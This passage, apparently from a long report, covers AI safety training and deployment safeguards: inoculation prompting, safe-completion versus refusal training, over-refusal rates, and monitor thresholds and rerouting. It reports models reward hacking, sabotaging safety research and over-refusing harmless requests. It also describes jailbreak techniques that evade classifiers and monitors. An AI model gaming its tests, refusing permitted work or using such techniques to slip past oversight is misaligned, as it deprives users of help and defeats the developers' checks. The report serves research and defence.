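With a more specific instruction, inoculation can also reduce the narrow behavior. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model only on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four cheating instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, probably because it learned Python syntax and how to follow requests from the examples without learning to cheat.

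The wording of the instruction can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence starting with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues recommend testing instructions before training and choosing the one that most strongly draws out the bad behavior. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often fail to draw it out, perhaps because the model refuses them.

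### Side effects of inoculation

In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. The inoculation instruction can also become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the special format of the 90 answers, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time, but the rate was nearly 100% when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back. Some models also responded to an instruction with the opposite meaning. Tags in pretraining carry a similar risk.

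This side effect may be weaker when a model trains on its own answers. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the inoculation instruction, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's answers.

In reinforcement learning, inoculation may also lead the model to start cheating sooner, because the model reads the instruction while generating its answers. Azarbal and colleagues proposed a variant in 2025 called recontextualization. The model answers the ordinary request, and the developer grades the answer. The developer then adds an instruction that permits or requests the bad behavior and updates the model as if it had answered the altered request. If the answer exploited a flaw in the grading, the model learns to do so under that instruction rather than in general.

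Tan and colleagues report that this reduced the exploitation of badly specified rewards, and that Azarbal and colleagues also found the reverse, where reward hacking increased after they removed an explanatory instruction from the data. One possible drawback is that the model no longer trains on answers it would have given to the altered request. The trivia results suggest that this mismatch could strengthen the trigger, though those experiments did not use reinforcement learning.

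### Several treatments in one setting

Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that, in a late-2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Of the treatments Anthropic tested, inoculation most reliably kept the cheating from spreading to these other behaviors, although the models still cheated.

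Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation had misalignment scores of 0.25 to 0.36 across runs. Inoculated models also cheated, but their misalignment scores were similar to those of models that never learned to cheat. Removing the loopholes from the tests prevented both the cheating and the misalignment, but a developer has to find the loopholes first. In another replication, with different models, inoculation had no measurable benefit.

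They also tried to inoculate the model by first training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model expressed this view even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than with no treatment. This result suggests that documents may work poorly when they contradict an association the model already has, although adding documents about well-behaved AI helped in *Alignment Pretraining*.

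In *Countdown-Code*, inoculation nearly eliminated cheating once the inoculation instruction was removed, but honest performance dropped early in training and only partly recovered. Removing the bad examples beforehand and penalizing cheating during training both preserved honest performance better.

### Which treatment tolerates missed examples?

Penalties, dropping, and downweighting affect only the examples that a filter or monitor catches. The cheating solutions that corrupted Qwen2.5 got through a filter that checked only whether each solution passed. A penalty during reinforcement learning can still limit the damage from a mistake in the fine-tuning data, if the monitor catches the behavior when it reappears.

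Inoculation is least affected by missed examples, provided that the instruction is added to the whole dataset. Tan and colleagues tested it on a mix of 6,000 secure programs and 6,000 insecure ones whose requests contained a secret trigger. They added an instruction to every example saying that the assistant was evil only when the request contained an unusual token. This largely prevented the trigger from working, although the instruction did not name the trigger or identify the poisoned examples. If a developer adds the instruction only to flagged examples, the model still learns the behavior from the missed ones.

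Inoculating the whole dataset also makes false positives less harmful. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks when they inoculated clean data, though one model became worse at following instructions. The developer still has to know which behavior to describe. An instruction about insecure code might not stop the model from learning flattery from the same dataset.

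If bad examples have already affected a model, the most complete correction is to fix the data and repeat the fine-tuning from a copy saved beforehand. Further training on good examples corrects the model less completely. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o behaved well on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

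## Should a model refuse outright or answer in part?

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse. In refusal training, the model is trained on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, so it learns to sort requests into two groups. Its pretraining data can make this easier or harder, as the tests with medical questions showed. A refusal is the hard intervention, and a partial answer is a soft alternative.

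Sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse works well when a user states a harmful purpose, but badly for dual-use requests. Both honest and malicious users can use the information these requests seek, and the wording doesn't reveal which kind of user is asking. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two requests to o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training.

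o3 received two requests for the current, battery, wiring and misfire probability for igniting two grams of pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from 25 meters away. It treated the first as an engineering problem and answered in full. The second began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 refused it in one sentence. An attacker who gets the refusal only has to find the other wording. A developer could set a stricter rule, such as refusing every virology question, but then students and researchers would get no answers.

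### One request, three responses

Suppose a licensed fireworks technician sends the first request. If the model refuses outright, as o3 did with an unexplained apology, the technician doesn't get the numbers or learn what was wrong with the question. o3's full answer, which lists components and works through the calculation, saves the most time, but it helps a bomb-maker just as much, and a mistake in the numbers could injure someone.

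GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to give partial answers, declined to provide specifications or a misfire probability and explained that such details could enable harm. It directed the technician to fireworks safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft questions for the supplier or a circuit model with symbols in place of numbers. The technician could finish the job with this help, but the response is still close to a refusal because it contains none of the requested figures.

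The formula from the first section, V = B − p·H, shows when each response is best. Here p is the probability that the user is malicious, and the values for the benefit B and the harm H are invented.

| Response | Benefit B | Harm H | V at p = 0.01 | V at p = 0.1 | V at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Full answer | 1 | 20 | 0.8 | −1 | −13 |

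With these numbers, the partial answer is best when p is between about 2% and 60%. General information provides most of the benefit and operational detail causes most of the harm, so the curves have the shape that favors a partial weight.

### Rewarding the answer instead of sorting the request

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the first stage, fine-tuning, Yuan and colleagues add the relevant safety policy to a request and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. Another model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers. They then fine-tune on the original request without the policy, paired with the reasoning and the answer, so that the model learns to apply the policy unprompted. It learns to choose whether to answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse with a reason and some alternatives.

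Reinforcement learning follows, in which two reward models score each of the model's answers from 0 to 1, for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s). The reward is

r = h·s

In an invented example, detailed instructions for a weapon might score h = 1 for helpfulness and s = 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. The model therefore does best by including as much useful information as it can without lowering the safety score. Alternatives and clear explanations also count as helpful, so a refusal that includes them can get a high reward too.

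Multiplying the scores doesn't rule out small violations. An answer with slightly too much detail, at h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, would score 0.63, higher than the fully compliant explanation. The safety score has to fall steeply enough near the boundary to prevent this.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, the model refused any request that looked too much like one for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The model may describe in general terms how car thieves work, but may not give steps or help with troubleshooting. Intent still matters in extreme cases. If a user mentions wanting to blow up a building, the model should withhold even general information that it would give to anyone else.

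### Results against refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each, and a reasoning model graded the answers.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in much more than safety training, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the method's effect.

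In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale favors the new method here, because a bare refusal scores 1 by definition and adding some safety education is enough to score 2. The gains on harmless and dual-use prompts were small but significant.

The remaining failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a blog post about the same work, attributes this to models being more cautious about risky content even when they comply. A refusal-trained model that misreads a request tends to answer it in full.

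People also compared answers to 2,000 prompts from the same pool, on illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was a third lower with safe-completion training. GPT-5's share was half of o3's. OpenAI chose the reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, so they could easily have missed a dangerous detail in a technical answer.

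### Adjusting refusals without retraining

Operators, the companies that build products on a model, may want it to refuse more or less readily than its developer intended. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, proposed a way to change this in a finished model. In the fine-tuning data, they put one marker in front of every refusal and a different marker in front of every ordinary answer. The trained model begins each reply by predicting one of the markers, and the rest of the reply usually matches it. The operator sets a threshold T, and the model refuses if

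P(refusal marker | request) > T

If the model gives the refusal marker a probability of 0.3, an operator who sets the threshold T to 0.1 gets a refusal, and one who sets it to 0.5 gets an answer. The model still either refuses or answers, but the operator can now adjust when it refuses.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a dataset with five reasons for refusing, such as safety or missing information. They tested it on 1,000 requests that it should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. With no threshold set, adding refusal markers cut the rate of wrong refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%. Setting the threshold, T, to 0.1 raised the rate to 22.8%.

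A separate marker for each reason for refusing gave finer control. Setting the threshold to 0.1 for two of the reasons raised correct refusals from about 85% to 90% in one category and 94% in the other, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. The model already refused about 99% of unsafe requests, so the experiment shows little about adjusting those refusals.

The reply doesn't always match the marker. In one test, the model refused in 46 of the 323 replies that began with the answer marker. Users could also try to insert that marker themselves to avoid a refusal, so Jain and colleagues advise against giving API users access to it.

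OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related control. OpenAI trained the model so that it can refuse more conservatively, covering more dual-use risks, when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk.

### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

*XSTest* (2023) is a handwritten set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so refusing any of them is a mistake. It also includes unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that XSTest has 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts, and notes that it may be getting too easy.

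Llama 3 could already answer questions such as "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?", so *OR-Bench* (2024) uses subtler prompts. Llama 3 70B refused one of them, a request for legitimate ways to protect assets from being discovered.

Partial answers are harder to score. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) puts partial refusals in a separate category. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) counts a partial refusal of a harmless request as an over-refusal, whereas OpenAI's helpfulness scale could give the same reply 3 out of 4. A model that hedges on everything could therefore score well on one measure and poorly on another.

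By 2026, refusals of harmless requests had become rare in developers' own tests. *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 0.06% for that model, compared with 0.41% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.71% for Opus 4.6. But Mythos Preview also responded harmfully to 2.16% of harmful requests, against 0.73% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the difference came from requests about illegal and controlled substances.

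A low over-refusal rate can therefore mean that a model is more willing to answer in general, without being any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a similar pattern in security tasks. Without its production safeguards, the model helped with harmless and dual-use tasks more often than any other model tested, but it refused malicious ones least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

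OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both measures over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, which would mean it distinguishes the requests better. It is also less likely to add needless or judgmental caveats.

These rates are for models without external classifiers, which can block far more. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

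### The case against partial answers

Someone could ask for an overview in one conversation and a missing detail in another, then combine the answers. The safe-completion reward is a weak defense against this because it scores each answer separately. If combining answers raised the harm of a partial answer from 1 to 10 in the fireworks example, a partial answer would be best only when p was between 4% and 6%, and refusal would be best above that. Refusal training has a similar weakness, since the model fully answers any request that looks harmless by itself.

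OpenAI responds by combining safety signals from different conversations and treating higher-risk accounts more strictly. It tested Astra with and without these combined signals on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent, and found significant gains over earlier models. In OpenAI's separate cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these tests measures whether an attacker could assemble a working procedure from individually acceptable answers. Linking conversations also does little against someone who uses several accounts, or models from several companies.

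A model may also misjudge which details are safe to include in a partial answer, whereas a refusal only requires it to recognize a dangerous topic. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of recent models but gave longer and more detailed answers than was desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous.

The best reply to this objection is that safe-completion models made milder mistakes, but even a model whose mistakes are milder on average could occasionally give an attacker the one detail they need. The more cautious method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and steers the refusal toward an explanation and safe alternatives, so the model doesn't have to decide how much of a hazardous answer to give.

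A partial answer can also leave the user unaware that the model withheld something. A laboratory worker who asks how to clean up a particular chemical and gets only general advice might conclude that no special procedure exists. Yuan and colleagues reward the model for explaining refusals clearly, but their description of a partial answer doesn't require it to mention what it left out.

Claude Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research requests, described in the first section, left users with the same problem. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to them in June, and Anthropic then reversed the policy. Flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. But such notices also help attackers find the boundary.

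### Correcting wrong refusals and wrong answers

A user who gets a wrong refusal can explain the purpose of the request, rephrase it or ask for only the general part. Attackers can do the same, which limits how much a model should trust an explanation. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations working on beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity projects can also apply for Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable but without the strong safeguards in those areas. If an answer seems vague, the user can ask whether the model left anything out, and should check any safety-critical detail against another source. A user who receives a harmful answer can report it.

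An operator whose model has refusal markers can raise the threshold for the category that causes wrong refusals without changing the others. To prevent harmful answers, the operator can lower a threshold or add instructions to the system prompt. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions on its chat site than through the API without a system prompt. The operator can suspend a user's account after a harmful answer, but the user will already have read it.

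A developer can reduce wrong refusals by training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When Jain and colleagues added about 1,000 such examples to about 10,000 refusals, wrong refusals fell from 31.8% to 18.2%, even without markers. Without such examples, a model can start refusing questions on unrelated subjects. One model, trained to refuse questions about recent or unclear dates but not to answer similar acceptable ones, began refusing about 15% of ordinary trivia questions.

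If the refusals come from an external classifier, the developer can adjust the classifier instead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

The developer can train the model on requests that produced harmful answers and keep those requests as a permanent test. OpenAI retested Astra with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked.

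## Where should a monitor's threshold be set, and what should follow a flag?

Refusal training fails when a user finds wording that the model doesn't treat as harmful, so developers also run monitors, separate classifiers that check the model while people use it. An input monitor scores the user's request, and an output monitor scores the answer as the model writes it. An activation monitor scores the model's internal activity, usually with a probe like the one Li and colleagues fitted to detect toxicity.

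The developer has to choose the threshold at which the monitor flags an exchange and what happens after a flag. These choices depend on each other, because a threshold that would be too strict if every flag blocked the user may be reasonable if a flag only triggers a closer look.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has 95% recall and a false positive rate (the share of harmless exchanges that it flags) of 0.1%. It catches 95 harmful exchanges and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is

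95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the monitor's flags are wrong, even though it correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless exchanges, because only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful. Lowering the threshold makes this worse. If doing so raised recall to 98% and the false positive rate to 0.5%, the monitor would catch three more harmful exchanges a day but flag 40,000 more harmless ones.

A second check on the flagged exchanges helps much more. If it confirms 98% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, about 93 true flags and 200 false ones remain, and precision rises to 93/293, or 32%. Recall falls only from 95% to 93%. The second check can't recover the five harmful exchanges that the monitor did not flag.

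This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, so that the second is as accurate on exchanges the monitor misclassified as on any others. Two classifiers trained on the same examples could easily both flag a toxicologist's question as a poisoner's. If the second check confirmed half of the false flags, 5,000 would remain and precision would be below 2%. Attackers also look for wording that gets past both checks, which makes the checks' misses less independent too.

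### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as they streamed to the user. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of allowed and forbidden content, so it could cover a new threat by changing the text and generating new examples. The system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation, which made it hard to use widely.

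*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and two kinds of attack that got past the older design. A reconstruction attack scatters a harmful request through harmless text, for example as fragments in a computer program, and has the model reassemble it. An obfuscation attack makes the model disguise its answer. One example poses the production of hydrochloric acid as a riddle about capturing "winter's breath", so a classifier that checks only the answer has only the riddle to go on. Such attacks also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

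The successor reads each answer together with the request, which makes disguises easier to spot. To save computation, it works in two stages:

1. A linear probe scores every exchange, using activations that the chatbot has already computed.
2. If the score is above a threshold, a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange.
3. The system combines the scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

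The probe takes very little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model. They smooth the probe's scores over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't block a whole answer.

They tested the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a monitor would do without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%. At 10 million exchanges a day, the larger classifier would check about 550,000 and the system would refuse 5,000. If only 100 exchanges were harmful, as in the invented example, at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes.

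The next table compares four versions. Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
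| One classifier reading both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The savings are large and clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts against the probe version. At the rate for the pair of classifiers in the third row, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the lower count doesn't show that the probe version is stronger. No tester found a single jailbreak that got either system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the paid program did find universal jailbreaks for the pair of classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

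The fall in refusals also depends on which version the probe version is compared with. Its refusal rate is far below the original 0.38%, but only a little below the 0.073% for the older design in this table, and slightly above the rates for the two versions in between.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether the two checks are independent. On jailbreak attempts, the larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the small classifier's, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either alone. This suggests that the probe and the larger classifier miss different attacks. The results don't show whether they also make different mistakes on harmless traffic, which determines how many false flags remain after the second check.

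### Google's probes for Gemini

Requests for help with cyberattacks are harder to monitor than weapons questions because they closely resemble ordinary security work and programming. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect these requests in the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kramár and colleagues had the most difficulty with long prompts. A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. If 20 tokens in a 100-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.2. In a 10,000-token prompt with the same 20 tokens, the average is 0.002, so the probe misses a request hidden in a long document. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they changed how the probe combines its scores. One version uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. The version they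 selected takes a weighted average over every run of 10 tokens and keeps the highest, which should make it less sensitive to a single odd token.

Each threshold was chosen to minimize a weighted sum of the error rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. This weighting is sensible when harm is rare, because a small increase in the false alarm rate affects so many people.

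They also combined the probe with a language model, using two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower threshold pass, those that score above the upper threshold are flagged, and the language model decides the rest. Sending it about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. Unlike in Anthropic's design, a harmless prompt that the probe scores above the upper threshold is flagged without a second check.

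Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues studied only requests, not answers, and acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who keep adapting to the monitor.

### What should follow a flag?

Blocking the exchange is only one of several possible responses.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Block | No answer | Rephrase and try again |
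| Warn or pause | A short delay | Ignore the warning and learn where the limit is |
| Ask for verification | Delay and less privacy | Pose as a professional or steal a verified account |
| Send to a less capable model | A weaker answer | Use whatever the weaker model provides |
| Limit the account | Possible loss of access for unrelated work | Open another account |
| Only log it | Less privacy | Use the answer before anyone checks the log |

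The best response to a flag depends on the probability p that the flagged user is malicious. Suppose a full answer has a benefit of 1 and, if the user is malicious, a harm of 100. A weaker model's answer has a benefit of 0.9 and a harm of 20, and a block has neither. If the value of each response is its benefit minus p times its harm, the full answer is best when p is below 0.125%, the weaker model's answer is best between 0.125% and 4.5%, and a block is best above 4.5%.

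In the base-rate example, only 0.9% of the monitor's flags were right, so a developer with these values should send the flagged exchanges to the weaker model. Once the second check confirmed a flag, p rose to 32%, which justifies a block. Blocking at both stages would give up most of the value of the harmless exchanges, and rerouting at both would let too much harm through.

Account limits restrict an attacker's ability to keep rephrasing a request until one version gets through, which is possible when each exchange is treated separately. Against a monitor with 95% recall, an attacker who tries 20 independent rephrasings has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. Suspending the account after three flags lowers that chance to about 14%. A harmless user with a 0.1% chance of a flag on each exchange would reach three flags after about 3,000 exchanges on average, but a virologist, whose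 ordinary questions all look suspicious, could reach three in a morning.

Logging lets a company look for patterns across many requests and send some flagged exchanges to human reviewers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic introduced Fable 5 with mandatory 30-day retention of all traffic. Business customers objected, and Anthropic later developed a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure, where the customer does any human review by default.

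### How Anthropic reroutes requests

Anthropic reroutes flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another flag, because the original request is still in the conversation.

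Users can turn this switching off, in which case a flag pauses the conversation and they can edit the message or send it to another model themselves. Programs that use Claude through the API get only a stop signal unless the customer has set up a fallback.

Rerouting limits harm mainly because the second model is less capable, not because it refuses more. In Anthropic's results, reported by SC Media, automated attacks that ran for up to 400 turns and could back up and retry after a block succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, so these rates may not apply to realistic attacks, but they do show that an attacker rerouted to Opus 4.8 has a good chance of getting an answer, though from a model with weaker hacking skills.

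Anthropic deliberately sets the threshold so that it catches some probably harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and argues that it also protects against minor jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material in the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it.

Anthropic had to defend this argument within days of releasing Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic found in its own tests that less capable models could do everything in the Amazon report, which supports its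 claim that the bypass reached only the margin. Even so, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags harmless programming requests more often.

### Error rates and complaints

Antipov (2026), in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (roughly, "They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"), reported users' complaints that the restored Fable 5 was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat.

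At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on disruption and not a false positive rate. It is also a share of sessions, whereas the 0.05% from the shadow deployment is a share of exchanges. If each session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of exchanges. That is about five times the earlier rate, but Fable's safeguards cover more subjects.

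Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Some of this drop comes from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system) still go to Opus. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

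When Anthropic blocks a request before any output, it charges only if the request concerned biology, frontier AI development or copying the model by distillation. It reports its lowest false positive rates in these areas, so the rate in cybersecurity must be higher.

### Different access for different users

A monitor usually can't determine from a request for exploit code whether a professional tester or a criminal sent it. Verifying users lowers p for those who pass, which makes a higher threshold reasonable for them. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the public and restricted versions of one model, released in November 2026. Organizations and individual security researchers can both apply for Mythos, but individuals can apply only for the lowest of three levels in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

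OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels. It grew out of the identity checks the company announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026).

| Access level | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits |
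| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Code review, malware analysis, checking patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research |

OpenAI's safeguards also depend on how capable the model is. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Daybreak Red. Even after approval, an administrator has to enable reduced refusals for particular users or projects. This limits the damage if a customer connects a public product to an approved account by mistake.

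OpenAI also offers separate models to Daybreak Red customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse fewer risky dual-use requests. It released the model three days after delaying Astra because of Astra's hacking ability. Approved customers have to select GPT-5.6-Cyber themselves, since approval doesn't redirect their requests to it. Anthropic instead changes the safeguards around the same model. Both approaches leave the knowledge in the public model, whereas switching off a GRAM module would remove it.

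Approved users are still blocked from some work. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may stop permitted security work, and it bans some activities at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system to make it unavailable. OpenAI continued to block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems even for trusted users of GPT-5.5.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Applicants for Red Team Access must confirm that they use strong login protection and background checks, since a stolen account with weaker safeguards would be valuable to an attacker.

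Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from the leading models, which is the problem these programs address. A single threshold for all users can hinder defenders more than attackers, because attackers have more reason to keep rephrasing their requests or to use a model with weaker safeguards.

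### What a developer can change later

A threshold is the easiest of these choices to revise because it is a single number on the developer's server. A new value applies from the next request without retraining, and the developer can restore the old one just as quickly. A shadow deployment or a replay of stored traffic shows how many more exchanges a new threshold would flag before any user notices. The developer can also set different thresholds for biology and programming, or for verified and unverified users. Because developers can change thresholds so easily, outside measurements go out of date quickly. seconds0 tested Fable 5 on harmless exam questions in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* and warned that the rates were only a snapshot.

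Changing the response to a flag takes more work, because the product needs a notice, a fallback model or an identity check. Retraining the classifier on a new definition of harm takes longer still. To loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with expert advice, producing new training data, and retraining and testing the classifier. Moving the threshold alone could have reduced the flags sooner, but it would also have let through more of the dangerous requests, because the old classifier could not separate them well enough from harmless ones. Changing what a model such as GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requires training the model itself.

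A developer can't take back an answer that a user has already received. If a monitor misses a request for a working exploit, the developer can lower the threshold, suspend the account and warn the likely victims, but the attacker keeps the code. If an output monitor stops an answer halfway, the user still has the first half. This is a good reason to launch a very capable model with a strict threshold and loosen it later. Anthropic did this in biology, where a wrongly flagged student still got an answer from Opus.

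The argument is weaker in cybersecurity, because wrongly blocking a request can also do permanent damage. A hospital's security team that can't get help analyzing malware during an attack may lose patient records, and loosening the threshold the following week won't recover them. Security teams therefore need approval before an emergency, since even a two-day review would come too late.

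## What is gained by holding flagged outputs instead of discarding them?

Since developers can't always undo a harmful answer or a wrongful block, they may prefer to hold a flagged output until someone has looked at it more closely. This procedure, quarantine, has five steps:

1. Withhold the output so that nobody can use it.
2. Store it with the context a reviewer needs.
3. Review it.
4. Release it or delete it.
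5. Use what the review showed, for example to correct the classifier or, with the precautions that fine-tuning data needs, to train the model.

Blocking withholds the output and keeps no copy, so if the flag was a mistake, the developer has nothing to release. Logging stores a copy for later review but doesn't withhold the output, so the user gets it immediately.

### Actions, answers and accounts on hold

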